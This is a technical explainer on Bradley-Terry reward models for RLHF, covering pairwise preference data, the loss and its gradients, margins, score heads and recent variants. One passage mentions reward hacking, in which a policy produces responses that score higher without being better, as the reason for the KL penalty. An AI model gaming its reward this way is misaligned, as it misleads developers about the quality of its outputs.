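# Scalar Bradley-Terry reward models built on pretrained transformers

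## What a scalar reward model does

A scalar reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like the response. Developers of language models use that number as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out outputs and shifts towards the ones with higher rewards. The network usually begins as a language model already trained to predict text. Its developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small new layer that produces the score, then train the network on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person has picked the better response in each pair. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this the most common kind of reward model. It is usually called a Bradley-Terry reward model, after the statistical formula that connects its scores to people's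 choices.

### Why people compare instead of grading

Training a network to predict grades from 1 to 10 would work best if annotators shared a scale, but they don't. One person's 7 is another person's 5, and the same person may grow stricter over an afternoon. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) describes a study of images in which researchers had to run eight extra experiments to bring the scores from seven sessions onto one scale. People can choose the better of two responses without a common scale. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) makes this point about conversations with chatbots. The experts who compared pairs of dialogues for that paper reached a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

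Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested scoring against comparison in seven experiments with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each experiment had 100 workers and one set of questions, such as the distances between pairs of cities or the ages of people in photographs. Workers were randomly assigned either to give numbers or to say which of two answers was larger. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which was larger, and counted the errors in both sets.

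In all seven experiments, people made fewer errors when choosing between two items than when scoring them. The gap was large for city distances (17% against 46%) but small for advertising taglines (29% against 31%), where the researchers counted disagreements because taglines have no correct rating. Choosing was also faster in every experiment, by a factor of 1.4 to 3.6. These results are a little surprising, because a list of scores contains every comparison between the items and more information besides. The researchers explain them by saying that people compare two things without first scoring each one.

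Comparisons also have a drawback, since a single choice carries one bit of information, while a score out of 100 can carry several. Shah and colleagues prove that comparisons give better final estimates only when their noise is low enough. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) argues that when picking the best few candidates from a large pool, a thumbs-up can be cheaper and easier to give than a comparison, even though it means different things to different evaluators. Their method uses ratings for a rough first sort, then comparisons to order the good candidates. Comparisons help most when candidates are close in quality, as two responses from the same language model often are.

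### Why reinforcement learning still needs a number

A comparison covers only two texts. The model being trained, called the policy, keeps generating new texts that nobody has compared, and each needs a reward before training can continue.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a network to supply the reward for reinforcement learning with simulated robots and Atari video games. This learning requires hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so having a person supply the reward throughout would take too much human time. Instead, the researchers showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long, asked which was better, and trained the network to predict the answers. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and the researchers estimated that the method reduced human interaction by roughly a factor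 of a thousand.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons mainly because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. It also tested whether comparisons are easier for a network to learn from, using simulated feedback free of human error. On the robot tasks, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better, so the results don't show a general training advantage for comparisons.

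### The Bradley-Terry model

Getting from choices to numbers is an old problem in statistics. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their solution in 1952, although the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had studied the same model in the 1920s. It assigns every item a positive strength *p* and sets the probability that item *i* wins against item *j* at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an item three times as strong as its rival should win three times out of four. The formula can predict the outcome of a contest from known strengths. Training a reward model uses it in reverse, to estimate the strengths from a record of wins and losses.

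Neural networks more naturally produce numbers that can be negative as well as positive, so reward models use a second form of the same model. Write each strength as the exponential of a score, $p_i = e^{r_i}$, and then divide the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

The symbol σ stands for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as the first score rises further above the second. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so the scores have no natural zero point. This difference is the logarithm of the odds that people will prefer the first item.

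Christiano and colleagues compare reward scores to Elo ratings in chess, which use the same formula to convert the difference between two players' points into the chance that one beats the other. Elo ratings use powers of 10 and divide the difference by 400, so one unit of reward score equals about 174 Elo points.

Suppose a reward model gives three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, the scores 2.0, 0.5 and -1.0. Their strengths are then about 7.39, 1.65 and 0.37, and either form of the model yields these predictions:

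| Pair | Score difference | Odds | Probability | Elo equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.5 | 4.5 to 1 | 0.82 | about 260 points |
| B over C | 1.5 | 4.5 to 1 | 0.82 | about 260 points |
| A over C | 3.0 | 20 to 1 | 0.95 | about 520 points |

The last row follows from the two above it because the odds multiply (4.5 times 4.5 is about 20). Treating people's preferences this way is a strong assumption. A group of raters might mostly prefer A to B for its tone, B to C for its accuracy, and C to A for its brevity. No three scores can reproduce those preferences, since the model puts all responses to a prompt on a single line from worse to better. Lambert describes the formula as a useful approximation that often works well.

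A reward model computes a score $r(x, y)$ from the text of a prompt *x* and a response *y*. Training adjusts this function until the responses people chose tend to score above the ones they rejected. A chess federation can store one rating per player and update it after each game, but there are too many possible responses to store a rating for each. Computing the score from the text also lets the model score a response that no person has read.

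### Tokens, hidden states and the end of a sequence

The function is almost always a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer updates the vector at each position with information from other positions. The last layer's vector at each position is called the hidden state. In a language model, one further layer converts this hidden state into a probability for each possible next token.

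The causal mask lets the hidden state at each position depend only on the token at that position and earlier tokens. Without the mask, a language model in training could copy the next token instead of learning to predict it. In a reward model, only the hidden state at the last token can draw on the whole prompt and response. The hidden state at the third word of the response, for example, contains no information from the words after it.

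That last token is often the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, which language models learn to produce when a response is complete. In the default design that Lambert describes, a linear layer turns the hidden state at the last real token, usually the EOS token, into the score, in effect by taking a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries.

### The three stages of training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the procedure that later work treats as standard. It starts from a pretrained language model, here GPT-3, which could continue any text from the internet but often failed to do what a user asked.

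The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote examples of good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on these with the usual next-token prediction objective. The resulting model already answers in roughly the right manner, and both later stages build on it.

In the second stage, the contractors ranked several outputs from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. They then removed the fine-tuned model's word-predicting layer and trained the model to give each response a single score, with higher scores for the responses the contractors preferred. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model helps with data this noisy because it predicts a probability for each choice, which allows for contractors sometimes preferring the lower-scored response.

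The third stage is reinforcement learning, which needs no new human judgements. The policy starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model. It receives one of about 31,000 further prompts and writes a response, the reward model scores that response, and an algorithm updates the policy. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes responses more likely when they receive more reward than expected and less likely when they receive less, while limiting how much one update can change the policy. A value function, which is a network that predicts from a partial response how much reward is still to come, provides the expected reward. If the expected reward for the example prompt were 0.5, PPO would make A more likely, because it scored 1.5 higher, and C less likely, because it scored 1.5 lower. B's likelihood would stay roughly the same.

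The policy does not maximize the score alone. Its full reward for a response is

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the probability that the policy gives the response, π with the subscript SFT is the probability that the fine-tuned model from the first stage gives it, and β sets the strength of the second term. This second term is the KL penalty, short for Kullback-Leibler, and it makes the policy lose reward, on average, as its output distribution moves away from that of the fine-tuned model.

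The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation. It was trained on a limited set of responses, and a policy trained to score well can produce responses that score higher without being better, which is known as reward hacking. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) still counts this among the main weaknesses of scalar reward models, especially when the policy's outputs differ from the reward model's training data. Ouyang and colleagues also point to a second remedy, which is to repeat the last two stages by collecting comparisons of the newest policy's responses, training a new reward model on them, and then training a new policy.

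The procedure worked well enough to change how companies build language models. Contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### Where scalar reward models stand in 2026

Developers now prefer verifiable rewards where a program can check the answer, for instance by running tests on code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, reserves learned reward models for qualities that no program can check, such as open-ended helpfulness. For these qualities, generative reward models, which write out a judgement in words, are an alternative to scalar models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek has replaced scalar models with a generative one. The choice depends partly on how much computation each kind needs. In *Fast-Slow Thinking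 RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found generative models better on hard comparisons and scalar models better on easy ones, with the written judgements taking orders of magnitude more computation.

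## The Bradley-Terry loss

Developers train a reward model by minimizing a loss, a number that falls as the model's predictions improve. They derive the loss by maximum likelihood, a standard statistical method that looks for the model under which the recorded data would have been most probable. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of a single recorded comparison is σ(Δ), where the score gap Δ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score.

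### From recorded choices to a loss

If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of σ(Δ) over all pairs. A product of a hundred thousand probabilities is far too small for a computer to work with, so developers take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. They then flip the sign, so that lower is better, and average over the *N* pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma(\Delta_i), \qquad \Delta_i = r_\theta(x_i, y_{c,i}) - r_\theta(x_i, y_{r,i})$$

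Here θ stands for the network's weights, and the subscripts *c* and *r* mark the chosen and rejected responses. Lambert points out that the logarithm has to come before averaging, because maximizing the average probability is a different objective. Lowering one pair's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 hardly changes an average of probabilities, but it adds 2.3 to that pair's loss.

Papers write the loss for a single pair in two ways. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper uses the negative logarithm of the sigmoid, and a 2021 paper from Anthropic uses a form called softplus. Substituting the definition of the sigmoid shows that they are the same:

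$$-\log \sigma(\Delta) = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}} = \log\left(1 + e^{-\Delta}\right)$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on score differences. Logistic regression is the usual method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. A model that gives every response the same score has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, on every pair, so a reward model has learned something only if its loss on new pairs is below that.

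### Which pairs drive learning

Training adjusts the weights according to the gradient, which measures how the loss changes as each score changes. For the chosen response's score it is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_c} = -\frac{e^{-\Delta}}{1 + e^{-\Delta}} = -(1 - \sigma(\Delta))$$

The gradients for the chosen and rejected scores have the same size and opposite signs. Training moves each score against its gradient, so the chosen score goes up and the rejected score goes down. The size of each gradient, 1 − σ(Δ), is the probability the model gave to the rejected response being preferred.

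Take the three responses from before, with scores of 2.0 for A, 0.5 for B and -1.0 for C, and suppose that annotators might have recorded any of these choices:

| Recorded choice | Score gap | Predicted probability | Loss | Gradient on the chosen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | -0.05 |
| A over B | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | -0.18 |
| B over A | -1.5 | 0.18 | 1.70 | -0.82 |
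| C over A | -3.0 | 0.05 | 3.05 | -0.95 |

Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin contribute little, and most of the learning comes from pairs it orders wrongly or scores almost equally. This is efficient when the labels are right. But if an annotator prefers A and clicks B by mistake, that pair pushes the scores the wrong way with a strength of 0.82, as much as 4.5 correct labels push them the right way. No pair can push with a strength above 1, which limits the damage from a single mistake.

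Training settles at the gap where the predicted probability that A is preferred matches the share of people who choose A. If 82% of people prefer A to B, that gap is 1.5. At that point, 82% of the labels push the gap wider with a strength of 0.18, and the other 18% push it narrower with a strength of 0.82, so the two effects cancel. If everyone chose A, every label would push the gap wider, and the scores would keep moving apart for as long as training continued. Developers usually go through the data only once, which Lambert describes as a precaution against overfitting.

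A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people choose each response. Among all the pairs where it predicts an 80% chance that people will choose a certain response, they choose it 80% of the time. Calibration differs from accuracy, which is how often the chosen response gets the higher score. Doubling every score in a calibrated model would leave accuracy unchanged but make the model overconfident. Its prediction for A over B, for example, would rise from 0.82 to 0.95. Researchers often measure calibration with expected calibration error. They group predictions by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average those differences.

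### What the formula assumes

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, work out what would have to be true of annotators for the formula to hold. Each response has one fixed quality. An annotator perceives that quality plus a personal error and picks whichever response seems better. The difference between an annotator's errors on the two responses follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, with the same spread for every prompt, pair and annotator. The chance of choosing a response is then the chance that the error difference is too small to overturn the quality gap, which is σ(Δ). Because every response has one fixed quality, preferences must also be transitive, meaning that if people tend to prefer A to B and B to C, they also tend to prefer A to C.

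The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a similar model in 1927, with normally distributed noise. The two models give similar probabilities for most pairs. If the noise has the same standard deviation in both, a score gap of 1.5 gives a probability of 0.82 under Bradley-Terry and 0.80 under Thurstone. They differ more when one response is much better. At a gap of 6, the worse response wins about once in 400 comparisons under Bradley-Terry and once in 2,100 under Thurstone. Because surprising choices are so much less likely under normal noise, their gradient on the scores grows without limit as the gap widens, whereas the Bradley-Terry gradient never exceeds 1. This makes Bradley-Terry safer for data with labelling mistakes. Sun and colleagues attribute its popularity in rating games to its better fit to results and more convenient mathematics.

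They also point out that there is little data about each response. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, 130 models had taken part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, which is plenty for estimating 130 strengths. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so the network has to generalize from each text to similar ones. Sun and colleagues prove that if the assumptions hold and quality varies smoothly with the features the network reads, the estimated gaps in quality converge on the true ones as comparisons accumulate. Their error bound is weakest for pairs far apart in quality, because people choose the same response almost every time and the comparisons provide little information about how much better it is.

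### Cycles, disagreement and competing criteria

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on cyclic preferences in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, using four datasets they built from ratings of honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction-following. In one dataset, honest responses beat truthful ones, truthful ones beat helpful ones, and helpful ones beat honest ones. Bradley-Terry reward models predicted between 50% and 63% of the choices correctly. That is close to the limit for any single score, since a ranking of three responses can agree with at most two of the three choices in a cycle. The researchers' own model got 100%. Because the cycles were constructed, these results show what each design can represent but not how often real annotators produce cycles.

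Their model gives each response a vector instead of a score. In the simplest version, with two numbers per response, the log-odds that people prefer response *i* to response *j* are

$$s(i \succ j) = v_{i,1}\,v_{j,2} - v_{i,2}\,v_{j,1}$$

If the second number is 1 for every response, this reduces to the ordinary score gap, so Bradley-Terry is a special case. If three responses have vectors 120 degrees apart, each response beats the next around the circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The network still processes each response only once, whereas earlier models that could represent cycles had to process every pair together.

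Zhang and colleagues also trained both designs on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether reward models favour the better response. With a backbone of 2 billion parameters, the vector model scored 82.3 on average and the Bradley-Terry model 74.9. With 8 billion parameters, the gap narrowed to 91.9 against 90.6. Policies trained with the vector model beat GPT-4 Turbo more often than those trained with the Bradley-Terry model, but they also wrote longer responses, which AI judges tend to favour. On a win rate corrected for length, the Bradley-Terry policies were ahead in 10 of 12 comparisons.

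Cycles can also appear when every individual is consistent. Suppose one person ranks three responses in the order A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) uses a case like this to argue that the Bradley-Terry assumption wastes data, because it would hold only if developers kept just one person's answers. A reward model trained on all three people's answers would give A, B and C equal scores and predict a 50% chance for every pair, when 67% of people prefer the majority's choice in each pair.

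Disagreement can distort the ranking even without a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2024 result that minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses in the same order as a Borda count, a voting method that gives each candidate a point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot. Suppose three of five judges rank the responses A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. Most judges rank A first, but B never comes last and wins the Borda count. If every pair were compared equally often, the fitted model would put B first and predict that 58% of judges prefer B to A, although only 40% do. Whether that is a fault depends on what developers want, since B is arguably the better compromise, but training with this loss applies the Borda ranking without anyone having chosen that voting rule.

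A 60-40 split between two responses could mean that everyone slightly favours one, or that two groups firmly disagree. Collecting more pairwise comparisons would not distinguish these cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the different types of annotator who made them, and that this requires rankings of at least three responses.

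Competing criteria cause trouble for a similar reason. While building Llama 2, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two can conflict. An explanation of how Ponzi schemes work scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety, a difference that a single score would have hidden. Separate scores are easier to inspect, but developers usually have to combine them before reinforcement learning. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that reward models with several criteria still assume transitive preferences if they add the criteria into one score.

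### Is a correct ordering enough?

Sun and colleagues reply to some of this criticism by arguing that when developers use a reward model to pick the best of several responses, only the order of the scores matters. The probabilities can be wrong, and the noise doesn't have to be logistic. It is enough that annotators are right more often than not and make fewer mistakes as the difference in quality grows. Bradley-Terry and Thurstone both meet these conditions, as do many other models.

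"Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling" argues that the Bradley-Terry loss is optional. It tests ordinary classifiers trained to predict, from a single response, whether that response won or lost its comparison. The score is the classifier's output before conversion to a probability. In more than 12,000 training runs, covering six language models and two datasets, each reward model picked the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally chose better responses, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong.

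Real labels are probably noisier than that. If independent mistakes explained why the InstructGPT contractors agreed only 73% of the time, each contractor would be wrong on about 16% of pairs. It is also unclear how far the result carries over to full-scale training. The labels came from existing reward models, with artificial noise added, and the models tested were small ones trained on fixed features from a language model. Developers normally train the whole transformer.

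The argument about order also doesn't help with cycles, where no correct order exists. It applies better to picking a response than to reinforcement learning with PPO, which uses the size of each reward. Suppose B's score rose from 0.5 to 1.9 while A stayed at 2.0 and C at -1.0. A would still be picked because the order would be the same, but PPO would now encourage B almost as strongly as A.

### Soft labels and ties

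The standard loss treats every choice as certain. If several people have judged a pair, developers can replace the single winner with a soft label *q*, the share of judges who preferred the first response:

$$\mathcal{L} = -q \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1 - q) \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

Here Δ is the first response's score minus the second's. The gradient on the first score becomes −(*q* − σ(Δ)), which is zero when the predicted probability equals *q*. Suppose three of five judges prefer A to B, so *q* = 0.6, and the current gap is 1.5. The model predicts 82%, so training lowers A's score and raises B's until the gap is about 0.4. Entering the five votes as separate pairs would give the same average gradient. Soft labels are therefore most useful when a dataset has only one row per pair, or when the labels come from an AI judge that gives a probability.

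When each pair has only one vote, developers can set *q* to about 0.9 for every pair to allow for mistakes. The gap then has a finite target of 2.2, even if every judge agrees. Christiano and colleagues built a fixed error rate into the prediction formula itself for a similar reason.

Developers can give a tie a soft label of 0.5, which pulls the two scores together. A more elaborate option gives ties their own probability by adding a threshold *t*. The first response then wins with probability σ(Δ − *t*), the second wins with probability σ(−Δ − *t*), and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With a threshold of 0.5, A would beat B 73% of the time, lose 12% of the time and tie 15% of the time. Developers can also leave out near-ties. Meta removed pairs with similar responses before training Llama 3's reward model, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

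### Adding a margin

Annotators can often say how much better the chosen response is, and the standard loss ignores this. For Llama 2, Meta's annotators marked the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure"). Meta then subtracted a margin *m* from the gap, with larger margins for stronger preferences:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$$

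With a margin of 3, a pair with a gap of 1.5 has the same gradient as a pair with a gap of -1.5 would have under the standard loss. The push on the chosen score rises from 0.18 to 0.82, and training keeps separating the two responses long after it would normally have slowed down. Meta tried a small set of margins, from 0 to 1, and a large set, from 0 to 3. The table gives the helpfulness model's accuracy in percent on new comparisons:

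| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The overall gain was half a percentage point at most. The large margins helped a little more on clear preferences but made the model slightly worse on the closest pairs. They also pushed the scores towards two extremes, which worried Meta's researchers because PPO can be sensitive to changes in the distribution of rewards. A margin also weakens the link between score gaps and probabilities, because it trains the model to produce wider gaps than people's choices alone would justify.

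Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit diminished as the amount of data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. This is plausible, since with more comparisons the model can learn from the choices themselves which differences are large. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) sets margins without the extra ratings, using the reward model's own confidence, and reports better accuracy.

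### Scaling the gap for each pair

Bradley-Terry assumes the same amount of noise for every pair, although a factual error is easier to judge than the tone of a poem. Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, relax this by giving each pair its own scale τ:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\tau \log \sigma(\Delta / \tau) + \rho\,\tau$$

The constant ρ controls how readily the scales grow. At each training step, the method finds the best scale τ for each pair from its current gap, within fixed limits, and then updates the network. Pairs with gaps near zero get small scales, and pairs with wide gaps get large ones. On a pair with a gap of 3, a scale of 5 raises the push from 0.05 to 0.35, so the scores continue to separate. On a pair with a gap of 0.5, a scale of 0.1 cuts the push from 0.38 to 0.01, so the two scores barely change. Developers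 can discard the scales after training.

Hong and colleagues tested adaptive scaling on three simulated robots, with preferences computed from the true rewards. The robots earned 6%, 9% and 28% more reward with it than with the standard loss, although the reward models' accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point. Reward models that ordered pairs about equally well thus produced noticeably different policies, which is evidence against relying on order alone. For language, they used direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The results therefore don't show whether adaptive scaling improves scalar reward models for text.

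### Predicting a range of ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) changes the output instead of the gap. Its model keeps the word-predicting layer of the language model and reads off the probabilities of the digits 1 to 9 as a distribution over ratings. The probability that people prefer the chosen response is the probability that a rating drawn from its distribution beats one drawn from the rejected response's distribution:

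$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_c(s) \sum_{k=1}^{s-1} p_r(k)$$

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, as before. Bradley-Terry corresponds to a continuous version in which every response's distribution has the same fixed shape and only the position varies. If the shape can vary too, the model can represent uncertainty as a wide distribution and disagreement as one with two peaks.

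It can even represent some cycles. Suppose response A is equally likely to score 2, 4 or 9, B to score 1, 6 or 8, and C to score 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of the nine possible combinations. But to get a reward, the researchers average each distribution into a single score. All three averages are 5, so the cycle disappears before reinforcement learning begins.

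The paper's headline improvement of 2.9% to 7.4% is over earlier reward models that had different backbones and training data. In a more informative test, the researchers replaced the new loss with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model, and performance fell by 1.1% to 2.1%. Adding a simple margin to the Bradley-Terry loss closes most of this gap. On role-play conversations, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.5 with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, 64.2 with a margin and 64.3 with the new loss. Adding labels of good, normal or bad for each response raised the average to 65.4, so in this test the extra labels helped more than the change from a margin to a full distribution.

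Those quality labels tie the ratings to an absolute scale, with bad responses at 1 to 3, normal ones at 4 to 6 and good ones at 7 to 9. On RewardBench, the expected calibration error for these three levels was 26.7% for the original language model, 10.6% after training with the new loss and 5.2% with the quality labels added. The calibration test did not include a Bradley-Terry model, so it does not show whether the distribution is better calibrated than ordinary scores.

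## Adding a score head to a pretrained transformer

The score head, the small layer that replaces a language model's word-predicting layer, usually has this linear form:

$$r(x, y) = w \cdot h(x, y) + b$$

Here *h* is the hidden state (normally taken at the last token), *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a single number called the bias. The dot product *w* · *h* is the weighted sum of the entries of *h*.

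### From language model to reward model

With a hidden size of 4,096, the head has 4,096 weights in *w* and one bias, for a total of 4,097 parameters. A backbone of eight billion parameters is about two million times larger. The layer that the head replaces has 4,096 weights for each token in the vocabulary, or about 524 million for a vocabulary of 128,000. Lambert's example code creates the head in one line.

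The backbone starts with its pretrained weights, but the head has none and must be initialized. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which draws each weight at random from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/(*H* + 1), where *H* is the hidden size. For a hidden size of 4,096, a typical weight has a magnitude of about 0.016, and the weight vector *w* has a length close to 1. Its direction is random, so the initial scores are unrelated to quality. Two responses to the same prompt also tend to have similar hidden states at the start of training, so the gap between their scores starts near zero and the loss near 0.69.

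Training then changes the head and the backbone together. The transformer reads the prompt with the chosen response and, separately, the prompt with the rejected response, using the same weights both times. The head scores both hidden states, and the loss depends on the gap:

$$\Delta = (w \cdot h_c + b) - (w \cdot h_r + b) = w \cdot (h_c - h_r)$$

The head's bias cancels in the difference between the two scores, so its gradient is zero on every pair and the comparisons never change its initial value. Hong and colleagues omit it from their formula.

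### The score as a direction

The dot product can also be written in terms of lengths and an angle:

$$w \cdot h = \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert \cos \psi$$

The double bars mean the length of a vector, and ψ is the angle between *w* and *h*. If *w* has length 1 and the bias is zero, the score is how far the hidden state extends in the direction of *w*. The hidden state for response A extends 2.0 units in that direction and the one for B extends 0.5, while the one for C extends 1.0 unit in the opposite direction, so its score is -1.0. Two hidden states that differ only in directions perpendicular to *w* get the same score.

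These distances are small compared with the lengths of the hidden states. In a reward model that Hong and colleagues built on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, hidden states were about 92 units long. At that length, A's hidden state would be only 1.2 degrees from perpendicular to *w*, and C's would be 0.6 degrees from perpendicular on the other side.

The gradient on *w* follows from the gap formula by the chain rule:

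$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = -(1 - \sigma(\Delta))\,(h_c - h_r)$$

Each pair therefore turns *w* towards the direction from the rejected hidden state to the chosen one. The gradient for *w* has a magnitude equal to the prediction error, 1 − σ(Δ), times the distance between the two hidden states. The backbone gets its gradient through the hidden states. Training pushes the chosen state along *w* and the rejected state in the opposite direction, each with a gradient of magnitude (1 − σ(Δ)) times the length of *w*.

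### Pairs that are far apart pull harder

Suppose an annotator prefers B to A, but the model scores A 1.5 higher. The prediction error is 0.82. The gradient on *w* has a length of 4.1 if the two hidden states are 5 units apart, and 33 if they are 40 units apart. The change in the score gap equals the step in *w* times the distance again, so it grows with the square of the distance. For the same prediction error, one step of plain gradient descent on *w* therefore changes the gap 64 times as much for the distant pair as for the close one.

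*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., 2025) extends this analysis to the whole network. The head's gradient is exactly proportional to distance. For the backbone, the paper proves only an upper bound that grows with distance, assuming that changes in the weights affect responses with similar hidden states in similar ways. Intuitively, when the transformer processes two responses almost identically, any change that raises one score tends to raise the other, so the gradients for raising one and lowering the other nearly cancel.

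Within each group of pairs with almost the same score gap, the gradients grew with the distance between the two responses' hidden states. On RewardBench, reasoning pairs had both the closest hidden states and the weakest gradients. A correct program and a copy with one logical error have nearly the same hidden states, whereas a refusal and a harmful answer have very different ones.

Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by a weight:

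$$\text{weight} = \frac{\mu}{\lVert h_c - h_r \rVert + \epsilon}$$

The numerator μ is a running average of the distance over recent batches, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With an average distance of 20, a pair 5 units apart gets a weight of 4 and a pair 40 units apart gets 0.5, so both pairs now pull on *w* with the same strength. Training treats the weight as a constant, so the network can't lower its loss by moving hidden states to change the weight.

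Xie and colleagues compared NormBT with the standard loss on two backbones, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and two datasets of about 80,000 pairs. Across the four settings, NormBT raised average RewardBench accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points and reasoning accuracy by 3.3 to 7.6 points. The other categories barely changed on average, though chat fell from 86.0 to 83.8 with Llama on the second dataset. Without the running average, the Gemma model averaged 67.8 on the first dataset, compared with 72.3 for the standard loss.

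The gains fit the explanation, but giving close pairs more weight is risky. Some pairs are close because one response contains a subtle error, and others because the two are equally good and the annotator's choice was nearly arbitrary. NormBT gives both kinds more weight. For Llama 3, Meta instead removed pairs with similar responses. Which approach works better probably depends on how carefully people labelled the close pairs.

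### How scores grow

Widening the gap between the chosen and rejected scores lowers the loss even when the model already orders a pair correctly. A linear head could widen it by making *w* longer, but Hong and colleagues found that *w* stayed close to its starting length of 1 in all four models they examined. They attribute this to the gradient of *w*, which is the product of the error and the difference between the two hidden states. The product stays small because the hidden states are close together early in training and the errors are small later. The backbone therefore has to widen the gap, by moving the hidden states further apart or lining up their difference with *w*. In both of the models they tracked, the distance between chosen and rejected hidden states kept growing through the epoch, and it grew much more for some pairs than for others.

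One paper argues that uneven hidden-state lengths are the main reason reward models generalize badly. Length multiplies the score, so a hidden state 10% longer in the same direction gets a score 10% further from zero. But the paper's plots suggest that this effect is small. The lengths run from about 174 to 186 in a Qwen2.5 model and from about 91 to 93 in a Llama 3.2 model, so length alone could raise a score from 2.0 to at most 2.14. Most of the growth in the gaps between scores must come from hidden states changing direction.

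To restrain the scores, they add a penalty called batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization (BSR), which is the square of the average score in each training batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BSR}} = \left( \frac{1}{2|B|} \sum_{i \in B} (r_{c,i} + r_{r,i}) \right)^2$$

Here *B* is the batch and |*B*| is the number of pairs in it. The penalty's gradient is the same for every score in the batch, although Hong and colleagues describe the penalty as acting on each extreme score separately. Scores of 3 and -3 for one pair cancel and add nothing to the penalty. Over many random batches, the penalty mainly affects pairs whose two scores are both high or both low.

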